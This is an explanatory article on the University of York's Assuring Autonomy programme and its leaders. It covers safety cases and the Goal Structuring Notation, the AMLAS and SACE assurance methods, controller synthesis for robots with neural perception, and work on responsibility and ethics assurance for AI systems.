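# John McDermid, Ibrahim Habli and the leaders of York's Assuring Autonomy programme

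## York's safety engineers and the founding of the programme in 2018

John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli are safety engineers at the University of York. Since January 2018 they and their colleagues have worked on how to argue that an AI-based system is safe enough to use. They began in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which McDermid directed, and have continued since 2024 in its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA). Richard Hawkins, Radu Calinescu and the philosopher Zoe Porter shaped much of what the group has published. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports research on engineering safety, has provided most of the money.

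Their field is safety assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system's makers have reduced its risks far enough. Much AI safety research tries to make systems behave better, whereas assurance concerns what a developer would have to show before anyone else should accept the system. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have worked on that problem for decades, and some of their failures have killed people. Their usual tool is the safety case, which researchers have started to borrow for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), for example, uses a York notation to set out an argument that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophe.

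### Safety cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting must be specified because almost anything is dangerous in some settings. Tim Kelly (2003) illustrated this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* by asking readers to consider arguing the safety of a house brick. The standard is acceptable safety because no engineer can promise absolute safety.

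British regulators adopted safety cases in response to disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Operators used to claim safety by meeting the regulator's code, but under the newer approach they have to construct the safety argument themselves. Many did this badly. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault analysis and almost no explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument.

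The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at York, is a way of drawing a safety case as a diagram. It grew out of the ASAM-II project, whose industrial partners included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the firms wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. McDermid published an early paper on the idea in 1994, and Kelly developed it in a doctoral thesis and later work.

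Hawkins illustrates the notation with a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin:

| GSN element | What it does | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | States the main claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Context | Fixes what the words of the claim mean | The pump is the device in the design document; "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable; "routine use" means use according to the user's guide |
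| Strategy | Gives the reasoning step | Deal with each credible hazard in the hazard log |
| Sub-goals | Break the claim into smaller ones | The makers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection |
| Solution | Points to evidence | Results of pre-release tests, supporting a further claim that nobody can credibly modify the pump after it ships |

The engineer keeps splitting the three sub-goals in the same way until each has its own supporting evidence. Even then, the conclusion is only probable. York's engineers take their model of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how evidence can support a claim without proving it and how exceptions can defeat that claim. For instance, if the hazard log omits a hazard, the pump can still hurt someone even when the diagram looks complete.

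By 2003, according to Kelly, GSN had been used for the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce's Trent engine controls and the extension of London's Jubilee line. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

### Careers before 2018

McDermid came to safety engineering through software. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), he recalled that he began about forty years earlier by applying static analysis (examining a program's code without running it) to a program of 5,000 lines. Around the same time, he investigated the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device. According to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*, he became Professor of Software Engineering at York in 1987 and twice headed the department, while advising the Ministry of Defence, Rolls-Royce, NASA and the US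 Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The University of York's *Our team* dates McDermid's first work on AI to the early 2000s, when he looked at neural networks for controlling Rolls-Royce engines and at adaptive flight control for NASA. He was also the lead author of Defence Standard 00-056, one of the main British military safety standards, according to the university's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*.

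Kelly worked at York from January 1998 and became deputy director of a Rolls-Royce research centre there. The British committee working on ISO 26262, the international standard for electronics and software in cars, brought him in to draft its material on safety cases.

Habli worked on geographic information systems, mainly for energy companies, before joining the same Rolls-Royce centre. His 2009 doctorate was on assuring families of related safety-critical products. In 2015 he won an industrial fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering and used it to work with the National Health Service on the safety of digital health systems.

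Hawkins had been a software safety engineer at BAE Systems and a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. He first joined York in 2001 and has concentrated on how to write safety cases.

Calinescu, who arrived in 2012 with a prize-winning Oxford doctorate, works on formal verification, which uses mathematics to check what a system can do. In 2017 he was first author of a paper, written with Habli, Kelly and others, on safety arguments for software that changes itself while running. A traditional safety case relies on engineers being able to assess the risks once, before the system goes into service, which was always doubtful and is impossible for a system that keeps learning.

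### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

Much of the criticism of safety cases is based on the loss of one aircraft. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case was only a year or two old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

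In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told an audience of nuclear engineers that the RAF's side had handed the whole safety case to the original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base took part, and few there knew that the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks not properly dealt with, including the fatal one. In a passage of the Review reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying, and called the result "paper safety".

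Haddon-Cave was also wary of GSN. He had seen GSN charts yards long, and he warned that a diagram with safety as its top goal can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. That warning applies to some extent to York's own teaching material. Kelly's 2003 worked example is about the control system of a factory press, and its top goal is that the control logic "is fault free".

The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made a similar but more general criticism. Hawkins summarises it as three problems: confirmation bias, assurance after the fact, and paperwork for its own sake. These problems reinforce one another. An engineer who starts on the safety case after the design is finished can no longer change much, and is under pressure to find that the system is safe.

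York's engineers had been making some of the same complaints. Kelly pointed out in 2003 that a company can have a document called the Safety Case but no actual safety case, if the document contains no convincing argument. In a later article, which Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers, Kelly listed seven traps, including safety cases that nobody opens again and coloured diagrams that make everyone feel reassured. Haddon-Cave also shared McDermid's and Kelly's view that the argument should be that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", shorten them, and write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

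On Haddon-Cave's account, the Nimrod accident is evidence against bad safety cases, not against the method. This is a fair point but a rather convenient one, because if every safety case that fails is found to have been badly written, no accident could ever count against the method.

A better reply is to change how engineers write safety cases, starting with when they begin. Kelly retold the story of a plant at Sellafield whose designers twice reached a firm proposal before the safety staff found hazards that ruled out a convincing safety case. The third design, which included the safety case among its requirements from the start, was acceptable. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and two colleagues also proposed separating the argument about risk from the argument about how far to trust the evidence, so that the second does not obscure the first.

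Hawkins's 2025 method goes further and requires developers to challenge their own argument at each level before building the next. In the pump example, they must consider that the design document may not match the manufactured pump, that a hospital may use the pump in unplanned ways, and that the hazard log may be incomplete. The log does turn out to be incomplete, because it omits allergic reactions caused by the materials in earlier pumps. The developers must then rebut each challenge, change the design or the argument, give grounds for confidence, or arrange checks and monitoring once the pump is in use. An independent review comes later.

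This addresses confirmation bias, at least in principle, but the developers still decide which challenges are significant enough to pursue. The simplified pump example illustrates the approach without testing it in practice.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of York called the evidence that safety cases reduce harm poor. The main review they found relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They considered reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully "little more than detailed anecdotes". A proper comparison would be very expensive, since no company is likely to assure the same system twice by different methods, and most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too. But the same money might do more good if spent on alternatives, such as detailed technical standards for each industry. They warned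 that their field risked "a crisis of legitimacy".

They have strong professional reasons to think well of safety cases, which makes their admission more credible. The evidence on the other side includes stories like Sellafield and Haddon-Cave's finding that a competent safety case would have saved XV230. That finding came from a thorough inquiry, but it is a judgement about what would have happened to one aircraft. Habli and colleagues also suggested that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, automating the writing could remove that benefit.

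### The AAIP's first year

The AAIP began with a review that Lloyd's Register Foundation published in October 2016. The review identified assurance and regulation, especially of safety, as among the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. The Foundation and the university announced their response on 10 November 2017, and Maritime London, the shipping industry's promotional body, published the announcement as *Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York announce £12m partnership* (2017). The Foundation would pay £10m and York £2m for an initial five years from January 2018, with McDermid in charge. York held the official launch on 5 July 2018.

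The fullest early description of the programme is Kelly's slide set from September 2018, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The programme had four strands: assurance and regulation in support of practical projects, fundamental research, training, and support for the international community. All four were to feed a shared "Body of Knowledge". Kelly asked how an engineer can see enough of what a system has learned, how to deal with learning that continues in service, and how to assure normal operation when safety analysis has traditionally looked for failures. Normal operation matters because a driverless car can hit somebody even when every part works as designed. Kelly expected many of the technical problems to have no known solution and said that York could not produce all the answers alone.

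For that reason, other organisations were to do much of the work, through "demonstrator" projects built around real prototypes or deployments. The first five covered assistive robots in Bristol, construction machinery with Volvo in Sweden, flexible manufacturing in Italy, medication in a Derby intensive care unit, and road vehicles in Japan. The University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) reported that McDermid opened a call at the launch for up to ten more projects, worth £100,000 to £500,000 each.

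Sources differ on the final number of demonstrator projects. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* gives 26, as does Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) lists 22, including seven in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three at sea. It reports that only one of the 22, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider working environment that the technology would enter.

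The programme's end date is also slightly unclear. The original contract would have run out at the end of 2022, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'* gives 2022 as the penultimate year. This fits the dates in York's summary, 2018 to 2023, but York's staff page lists Ana MacIntosh as leading the programme's delivery until 2024. The programme most likely ended at the end of 2023, with some handover afterwards.

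MacIntosh ran the programme's operations and its portfolio of outside projects from the beginning. Calinescu was a technical co-lead and Hawkins a senior research fellow. Kelly's slides also show Habli, Mark Nicholson, Rob Alexander, Chiara Picardi and Colin Paterson on the 2018 team. Nicholson developed a master's module on assuring autonomous systems, and Alexander worked on automated testing of robots. Paterson, who had returned to university in 2014 after a career in commercial software, studied machine learning. Picardi worked on reusable patterns of safety argument for machine learning.

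York's records show that Kelly's employment ended in June 2019. According to *Mentors*, a web page by a research fellow who had worked under him, he left for a post in the Church of England, where he became a parish priest. He has kept up an interest in assuring intelligent systems, but Hawkins, Calinescu and the others took over adapting his methods to machine learning.

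## 2018 to 2022: Hawkins and Calinescu on assuring machine learning and autonomous systems

Engineers normally check software against a written specification. A machine learning component has no specification in the usual sense, because it learns its task, such as recognising pedestrians, from examples rather than from an exact written definition. Autonomous systems also meet situations that their designers never listed. The York group set out to address both problems.

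In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues contrast newer autonomous systems with the Docklands Light Railway in London. Its trains run without drivers, but barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. A self-driving car has no such protection. A person asked to drive from York to London works out the details on the way, but the makers of a self-driving car must leave those decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the world.

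The group wrote one method for the learned component, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), and another for the system around it, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Hawkins is the first author of both.

### AMLAS: from a hazard to a number

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance work into six stages, which developers follow while they build a machine learning component. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a ready-made GSN argument with their own evidence.

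| Stage | What the developers produce | What they can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | The component meets those requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model, checked by expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
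| 3. Data | Requirements for the data, three separate data sets and a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers never saw, and a log of how the team kept it from them | The model meets each safety requirement |
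| 6. Deployment | Results of tests in the target system and a log of erroneous behaviour | The model still meets its requirements once installed |

The scoping claim is at the top of the argument, and the later stages supply its support.

The guidance has a running example in which a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing and the hazard is that it hits somebody. During scoping, the engineers work out that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement would apply equally to a detector built without machine learning.

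The engineers then turn it into something a tester can measure. The detector draws a box around each person, so "correct position" becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues refine this into sample performance requirements. The model must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and identify the presence of any person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They add robustness requirements, under which the model must work across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

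Most of the difficulty is in this translation. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements capture a "semantic gap", and they doubt that anyone can write a complete set of requirements for an open environment. Their 0.93 is an illustration, and they don't derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. The figure could also mislead, because if only 5% of images contained a person, a model that never detected anybody would score 0.95 on ordinary accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for similar reasons. They also point out that some errors are more dangerous than others, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

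The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the crossing, a team might reuse a public collection of pedestrian videos, but it would have to justify the narrow range of crossings in them. Completeness quickly becomes impossible, because a system that distinguishes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations. The team therefore has to find out which combinations are missing and explain why the gaps are tolerable. As an example of poor balance, the guidance cites a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

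Developers choose between candidate models using internal test data. Sufficiently independent verifiers then try to break the chosen model with data that the developers have never seen. This data is kept from developers because they can usually adjust a model to pass any particular test case without fixing the general weakness behind it. Mathematical proof can help, but only if the proven property is relevant to real driving. For example, a proof that a network's answer stays the same under any pixel change smaller than 0.06 is little evidence of how it performs in rain.

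Hawkins argues that a model's safety can only be judged within the system that uses it. For instance, how accurate a cancer-screening model must be depends partly on whether a clinician checks its output. Hawkins and colleagues also separate the argument that the model meets its requirements from the argument that its data and training can be trusted, a separation Hawkins had proposed in 2011. However, AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. If the engineers overlooked a hazard to the vehicle, a model could pass all six stages and still be dangerous.

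### SACE: the system and its surroundings

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* addresses that assumption. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues completed the first version in July 2022. In *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, dated 22 August 2022, the University of York called SACE the first method to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly to revise the verification stage.

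Developers first define the operating context, meaning what the system does by itself, where, and under what conditions. The right level of detail is hard to choose. For an office delivery robot, a description that only mentions "doors" is too coarse if some doors are translucent, because the robot's laser sensor may not detect them. Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable.

The engineers next look for hazardous scenarios by examining each decision. Suppose the robot can continue, slow down, change course or stop. For each option, they consider what is actually in the robot's path and what its software has detected. If the software has missed an object, continuing means a collision. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a self-driving car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there may be hit from behind.

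Developers then write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep the risk from those scenarios acceptable. For example, a car must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Engineers can calculate the distance from speed, braking performance and road friction, but they have to record and validate their assumptions about each.

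The most distinctive part of SACE deals with what happens when the system leaves its intended context. A farm robot designed for rain but not snow may be caught in sleet, and it has to detect that it has crossed a boundary, often by indirect means. A car, for example, might use the rain sensor that controls its wipers, with a threshold set cautiously low. Developers then need a strategy for minimising risk outside the boundary. Handing control to a person is often a poor choice. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering, and a car at 70 mph travels about a kilometre in that time.

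The top claim in SACE's model argument is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", yet the method covers only work done before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses part of the problem of safety after deployment. The surroundings of such systems change over the years, so operators need ways to detect inputs unlike those in the training data.

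### Calinescu and DeepDECS

Calinescu emphasises calculating what a system will do. His main tool, probabilistic model checking, uses a simplified model of the system. The engineer lists the system's states, such as "waiting" or "moving", and gives the probability of each move from one state to another (a discrete-time Markov chain). The engineer then writes a requirement in a formal language, for example that a robot has a probability of at least 0.9 of finishing its journey without a collision. A program calculates this probability across every path the model allows, whereas ordinary testing only samples some of them.

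The engineer can also leave some probabilities blank to represent choices by the controller, the software that determines how the system responds to events. The computer then searches for values that satisfy the requirements. This is difficult for a robot that uses a neural network, because the network sometimes misidentifies the robot's true state.

To solve this, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues proposed a method called DeepDECS in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022). DeepDECS measures the network's errors on test data, adds them to the map, and only then searches for a controller. According to the University of York, the method came from the team behind Safe-SCAD, an AAIP demonstrator project.

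Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, illustrate it with a robot that may meet another moving machine on its way between waypoints. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. A second piece of software checks each prediction as the robot runs, for instance by asking whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. The researchers sorted 49,000 test samples by whether they passed this check:

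| | Real collision course, detected | Real collision course, missed | Clear path, false alarm | Clear path, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check (28,843) | 2,302 | 180 | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Failed the check (20,157) | 2,786 | 353 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Among samples that passed the check, the network missed 7% of real collision courses and raised false alarms on 5% of clear paths. Among those that failed, it missed 11% of collision courses and raised false alarms on half of clear paths. The controller can therefore respond differently to the same prediction depending on whether the sample passed.

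In the robot's model, another machine is nearby 80% of the time, and when one is, there is a 25% chance of being on a collision course. A robot that never waited would therefore collide on 20% of stages between waypoints, which breaks the 0.9 requirement. The published error counts imply that waiting at every alarm would cut this to just under 3% but cause many needless delays. Ignoring the alarms that fail the check would save time but bring collisions back up to about 13%. DeepDECS searches for policies between these simple ones, and returns controllers that meet the requirement and that no alternative beats on both safety and speed.

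The second case study is about keeping drivers attentive in a car that drives itself under some conditions but may ask them to take over. The researchers evaluated both case studies in simulation. They also proved that adding runtime checks never worsens the best available set of controllers, and that no controller relying on the network can do better than perfect perception would allow.

The guarantee is about averages within the model. A probability of 0.9 permits a collision in one journey out of ten, which is acceptable here only because Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions cause damage and delay but are not catastrophic. The guarantee also depends on the test data representing what the robot will meet. More samples make the estimated error rates more precise, but they do not help if the warehouse lighting later changes. The model also assumes that errors on successive looks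 are independent. A network that raises a false alarm over a parked trolley will probably do so again on the next look, so the robot could wait much longer than the calculation predicts.

Later researchers have tried to weaken the assumption about data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) names it as a limitation of DeepDECS and proposes updating the network during operation, then computing a new controller from the updated error estimates. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates perception errors separately for each environmental condition. This should be better than averaging over conditions such as day and night, but it still requires good data for each one.

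### Turning social norms into checkable rules

Calinescu has also applied formal checking to social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. In 2022 he, Beverley Townsend, Habli and others described how ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users could turn broad principles into rules for a particular machine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave such rules a precise logical form, so standard reasoning software can process them.

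In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) combine this work into five stages: listing what the machine can do, agreeing the rules, checking them against one another, building the machine to follow them, and verifying that it does. Their example is a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook pasta and can call for help after a fall.

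One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. Automated checking shows that these rules conflict if the alarm sounds soon after someone has refused help. The researchers resolve the conflict by cutting the ban on calling to one minute.

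A different check reveals a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would be forbidden to call for help when it is most needed. The repair limits the ban to people who are responsive, so the robot must now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anyone answers.

These are real mistakes, but the example has only three rules, so a careful reader might have found them without help. The paper also unintentionally supports the case for formal checking. When Calinescu and colleagues later describe the finished robot in ordinary prose, they say it blocks the call unless the user agrees, which would bring back the fault they had just fixed.

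Software can show that two rules clash, but it cannot decide how long a robot should respect a refusal of help. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies such rules to a care robot while it runs. Academic experts who reviewed the rules disagreed about the purpose of one of them. Two thought it protected the user's autonomy, while another thought it merely stated a legal requirement. Calinescu and colleagues accept that there is no agreed test for when a set of rules is sufficient. They regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if the people involved cannot agree on rules, or if the robot cannot follow them.

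### Adoption, and how much evidence is enough

Hawkins and Picardi worked with Craft Prospect, a British satellite technology company, on a safety case for a system that detects wildfires from orbit. They applied AMLAS to the system's machine-learning parts. A wrong estimate of a fire's size or location could put firefighters in danger. McDermid and colleagues also report that AMLAS was used on a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and say that the group's work is influencing British standards for aerospace, cars and health.

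People outside York have used the methods too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, written without the AMLAS developers, for an emergency braking component that detects pedestrians. By its count, the process generates 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws heavily on SACE in its method for trains still at the concept stage. In 2024 McDermid and colleagues said that engineers had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE.

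This is good evidence that engineers can follow the methods and that AMLAS is clear enough for outsiders to use, but it isn't evidence that the methods reduce accidents. That would require the kind of costly comparison that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins thought unlikely to happen.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms of safety cases in general, including confirmation bias, a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and poor handling of uncertainty. AMLAS and SACE are a fair answer to the lack of guidance. The hidden verification data should also reduce confirmation bias, although the model arguments still begin by claiming that the system is safe, which Haddon-Cave had warned about.

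Others concern scope. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it enters service. This is right about the method's main focus. The paper also describes the safety requirements as always based on performance and robustness, which is slightly too narrow, because Hawkins and colleagues allow other requirements, such as interpretability, where they affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues also say that some of the guidance, especially on requirements and data, may help with other kinds of learning, but this leaves Kelly's 2018 question about systems that continue to learn in service largely unanswered.

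The most serious weakness is that neither method specifies how much evidence is enough. Two companies could follow AMLAS faithfully and produce a full set of documents, even if one required an accuracy of 0.93 and the other 0.99. McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed". They reply that the standards have the same problem, that worked examples help people to interpret the guidance, and that the work is unfinished. They would also rather judge each system's risk than set requirements by its "level" of autonomy, because a car that shares control with its driver may be more dangerous than one that needs no driver.

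That preference is sensible, but it makes a great deal depend on who decides which risks are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues observe in SACE that, for a self-driving car, the automotive engineers decide this while the passengers and other road users bear the risk.

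## From 2019: Porter on ethics and responsibility, and the group's advice to government and industry

When a hospital uses an AI system for advice on treatment, a doctor decides whether to follow the advice and the patient bears the risk. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) asked who is accountable if that advice contributes to patient harm in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which they submitted in May 2019. Tom Lawton was a clinician at Bradford's hospitals, and Zoe Porter, a former chief speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, was in York's philosophy department.

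Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It reads 48 items from a patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. Some fluid losses are missing from the record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor can see already has too much.

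Many philosophers, following Aristotle, hold people morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood what they were doing. The doctor controls the final choice but not how the system reaches its recommendation, and often cannot find out the reasons for it. Doctors can work out their own answer each time, but then the system adds little, or they can trust it blindly. The system's engineers have a similar problem, because nobody can fully specify good sepsis treatment in advance. Habli and his co-authors wanted hospitals to include developers and safety engineers when assessing accountability, but concluded that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility for the AI's decisions.

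### The responsibility project

In February 2021 UKRI, the national research funder, opened a £3m call for projects on responsibility for autonomous systems (UKRI, 2021). It offered each team £400,000 to £700,000 if the team brought in the social sciences, arts and humanities.

York won the maximum award, which the University of York's *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021) announced on 24 November 2021. Habli would lead the work for 30 months. The team would first clarify the concept of responsibility, then adapt safety assurance methods to it and produce a practical procedure for tracing who is responsible for a particular system. According to the University of York's *Project team*, the investigators included McDermid, Porter, the tort lawyer Phillip Morgan and the philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Paul Noordhof.

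The conceptual work led to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes four senses of the word "responsible", adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One of its cases is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while driving itself with a safety driver on board. The table applies the four senses to that crash.

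| Sense | When it applies | In the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Someone's act or omission was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the event | The driver failed to intervene, and Uber failed to give the car sufficient safeguards |
| Role | A task or duty comes with the job; it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties | The driver was the last safeguard, while Uber had to build the car properly and employ people who understood safety |
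| Legal | For negligence, someone breached a duty of care and so caused harm of the kind the duty covers; most crimes also require a guilty state of mind | The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and alone carried criminal liability; prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division |
| Moral | Someone caused the event, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; to deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care | The driver was negligent, but managers who neglected safety may deserve blame too |

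Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that an inquiry can stop at the nearest person and miss those who put that person in a nearly impossible position. They also explain that engineers can investigate causes without assigning guilt, because causing harm is only one of several conditions for deserving blame. NHS England, by contrast, has advised its investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame.

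Their longest example is an invented accident in which a crewless cargo ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous control. Salt has coated its badly maintained cameras, its software cannot classify an approaching vessel, and several of the other vessel's crew die in the collision. The operator isn't to blame for failing to send a steering command, since the link was down, but might be for failing to raise an alarm. The shipowner could have cleaned the cameras, and the manufacturer chose to declare the collision-avoidance system fit for use.

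This is more hopeful than the 2020 paper. Perhaps nobody controlled or understood a particular output of the software, but people did control the decisions about maintenance and approval that made the output dangerous. Breaking an accident into separate events therefore closes some, but not all, of the gap that Habli, Lawton and Porter had found. Porter and colleagues ask, but don't answer, when an engineer has done enough, given that no learned classifier will recognise every obstacle. They also don't apportion blame, though by the end of their example several firms may be morally responsible for the deaths, and a bereaved family would want to know which was most at fault.

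They rule out holding the AI itself responsible, arguing that it cannot choose to act differently. That argument is rather quick, since some philosophers doubt that people can either. But the conclusion is useful in practice, because it means a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it handed the decision to a machine.

### Doctors as "liability sinks"

The law can push blame towards the nearest human even when everyone understands the wider causes. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the doctor to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat in a machine. Their example is a system that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The system may be less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the doctor may not know this. The doctor could decide before consulting the system, but that only helps if the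 system agrees with the decision.

If the advice is wrong, a patient in England can usually sue the doctor more easily than the developer. To win a product liability claim, the patient must find and prove a defect in an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. Lawton and colleagues add that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. Courts also assess the defect as of the date of supply, so later updates do not count. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the hospital, as employer, can pay. However, the hospital is liable for the doctor only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor could in theory seek a contribution from the developer, but the developer's contract may exclude it.

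Lawton and colleagues suggest changing the design as well as the law. The system could predict what each treatment would do to the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could decide together. This gives the doctor a more familiar job. But the predictions may still be wrong in ways the doctor cannot detect, and they accept that product liability law would need reform to deal with defective information.

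The argument suits doctors, as Lawton acknowledged in his declaration of interests, which includes a lecture fee, his post as head of clinical AI at the Bradford trust, and the fact that he is "a potential liability sink".

### PRAISE: arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

PRAISE is for deciding whether to use a system at all, whereas tracing responsibility mostly matters after something has gone wrong. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) start with the structure of a safety case, drawn in GSN, and change its top claim so that the developer has to argue that using the system will be ethically acceptable for a given purpose in a given setting. They define "ethically acceptable" as meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", a test they take from the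 philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

The argument uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice. Safety is one part of the second principle, where methods such as AMLAS can supply technical evidence. The running example is a hypothetical robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station.

The developer begins by listing everyone affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, workers, the companies and the city council. The next three steps each produce a table, or "matrix", of what the service means for each group.

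| Step | What the developer must show | Robo-taxi example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benefits | Each group that is supposed to benefit will do so, and will continue to | Easier travel for passengers, cleaner air for residents | Measurements of mobility and air quality; consultation on how much each benefit matters to the people who receive it |
| 2. Risks | The service causes no unjustified harm | Collisions, filming of passers-by, worse performance around people missing from the training data | Estimates of the likelihood and severity of each hazard, with monitoring once the service is running |
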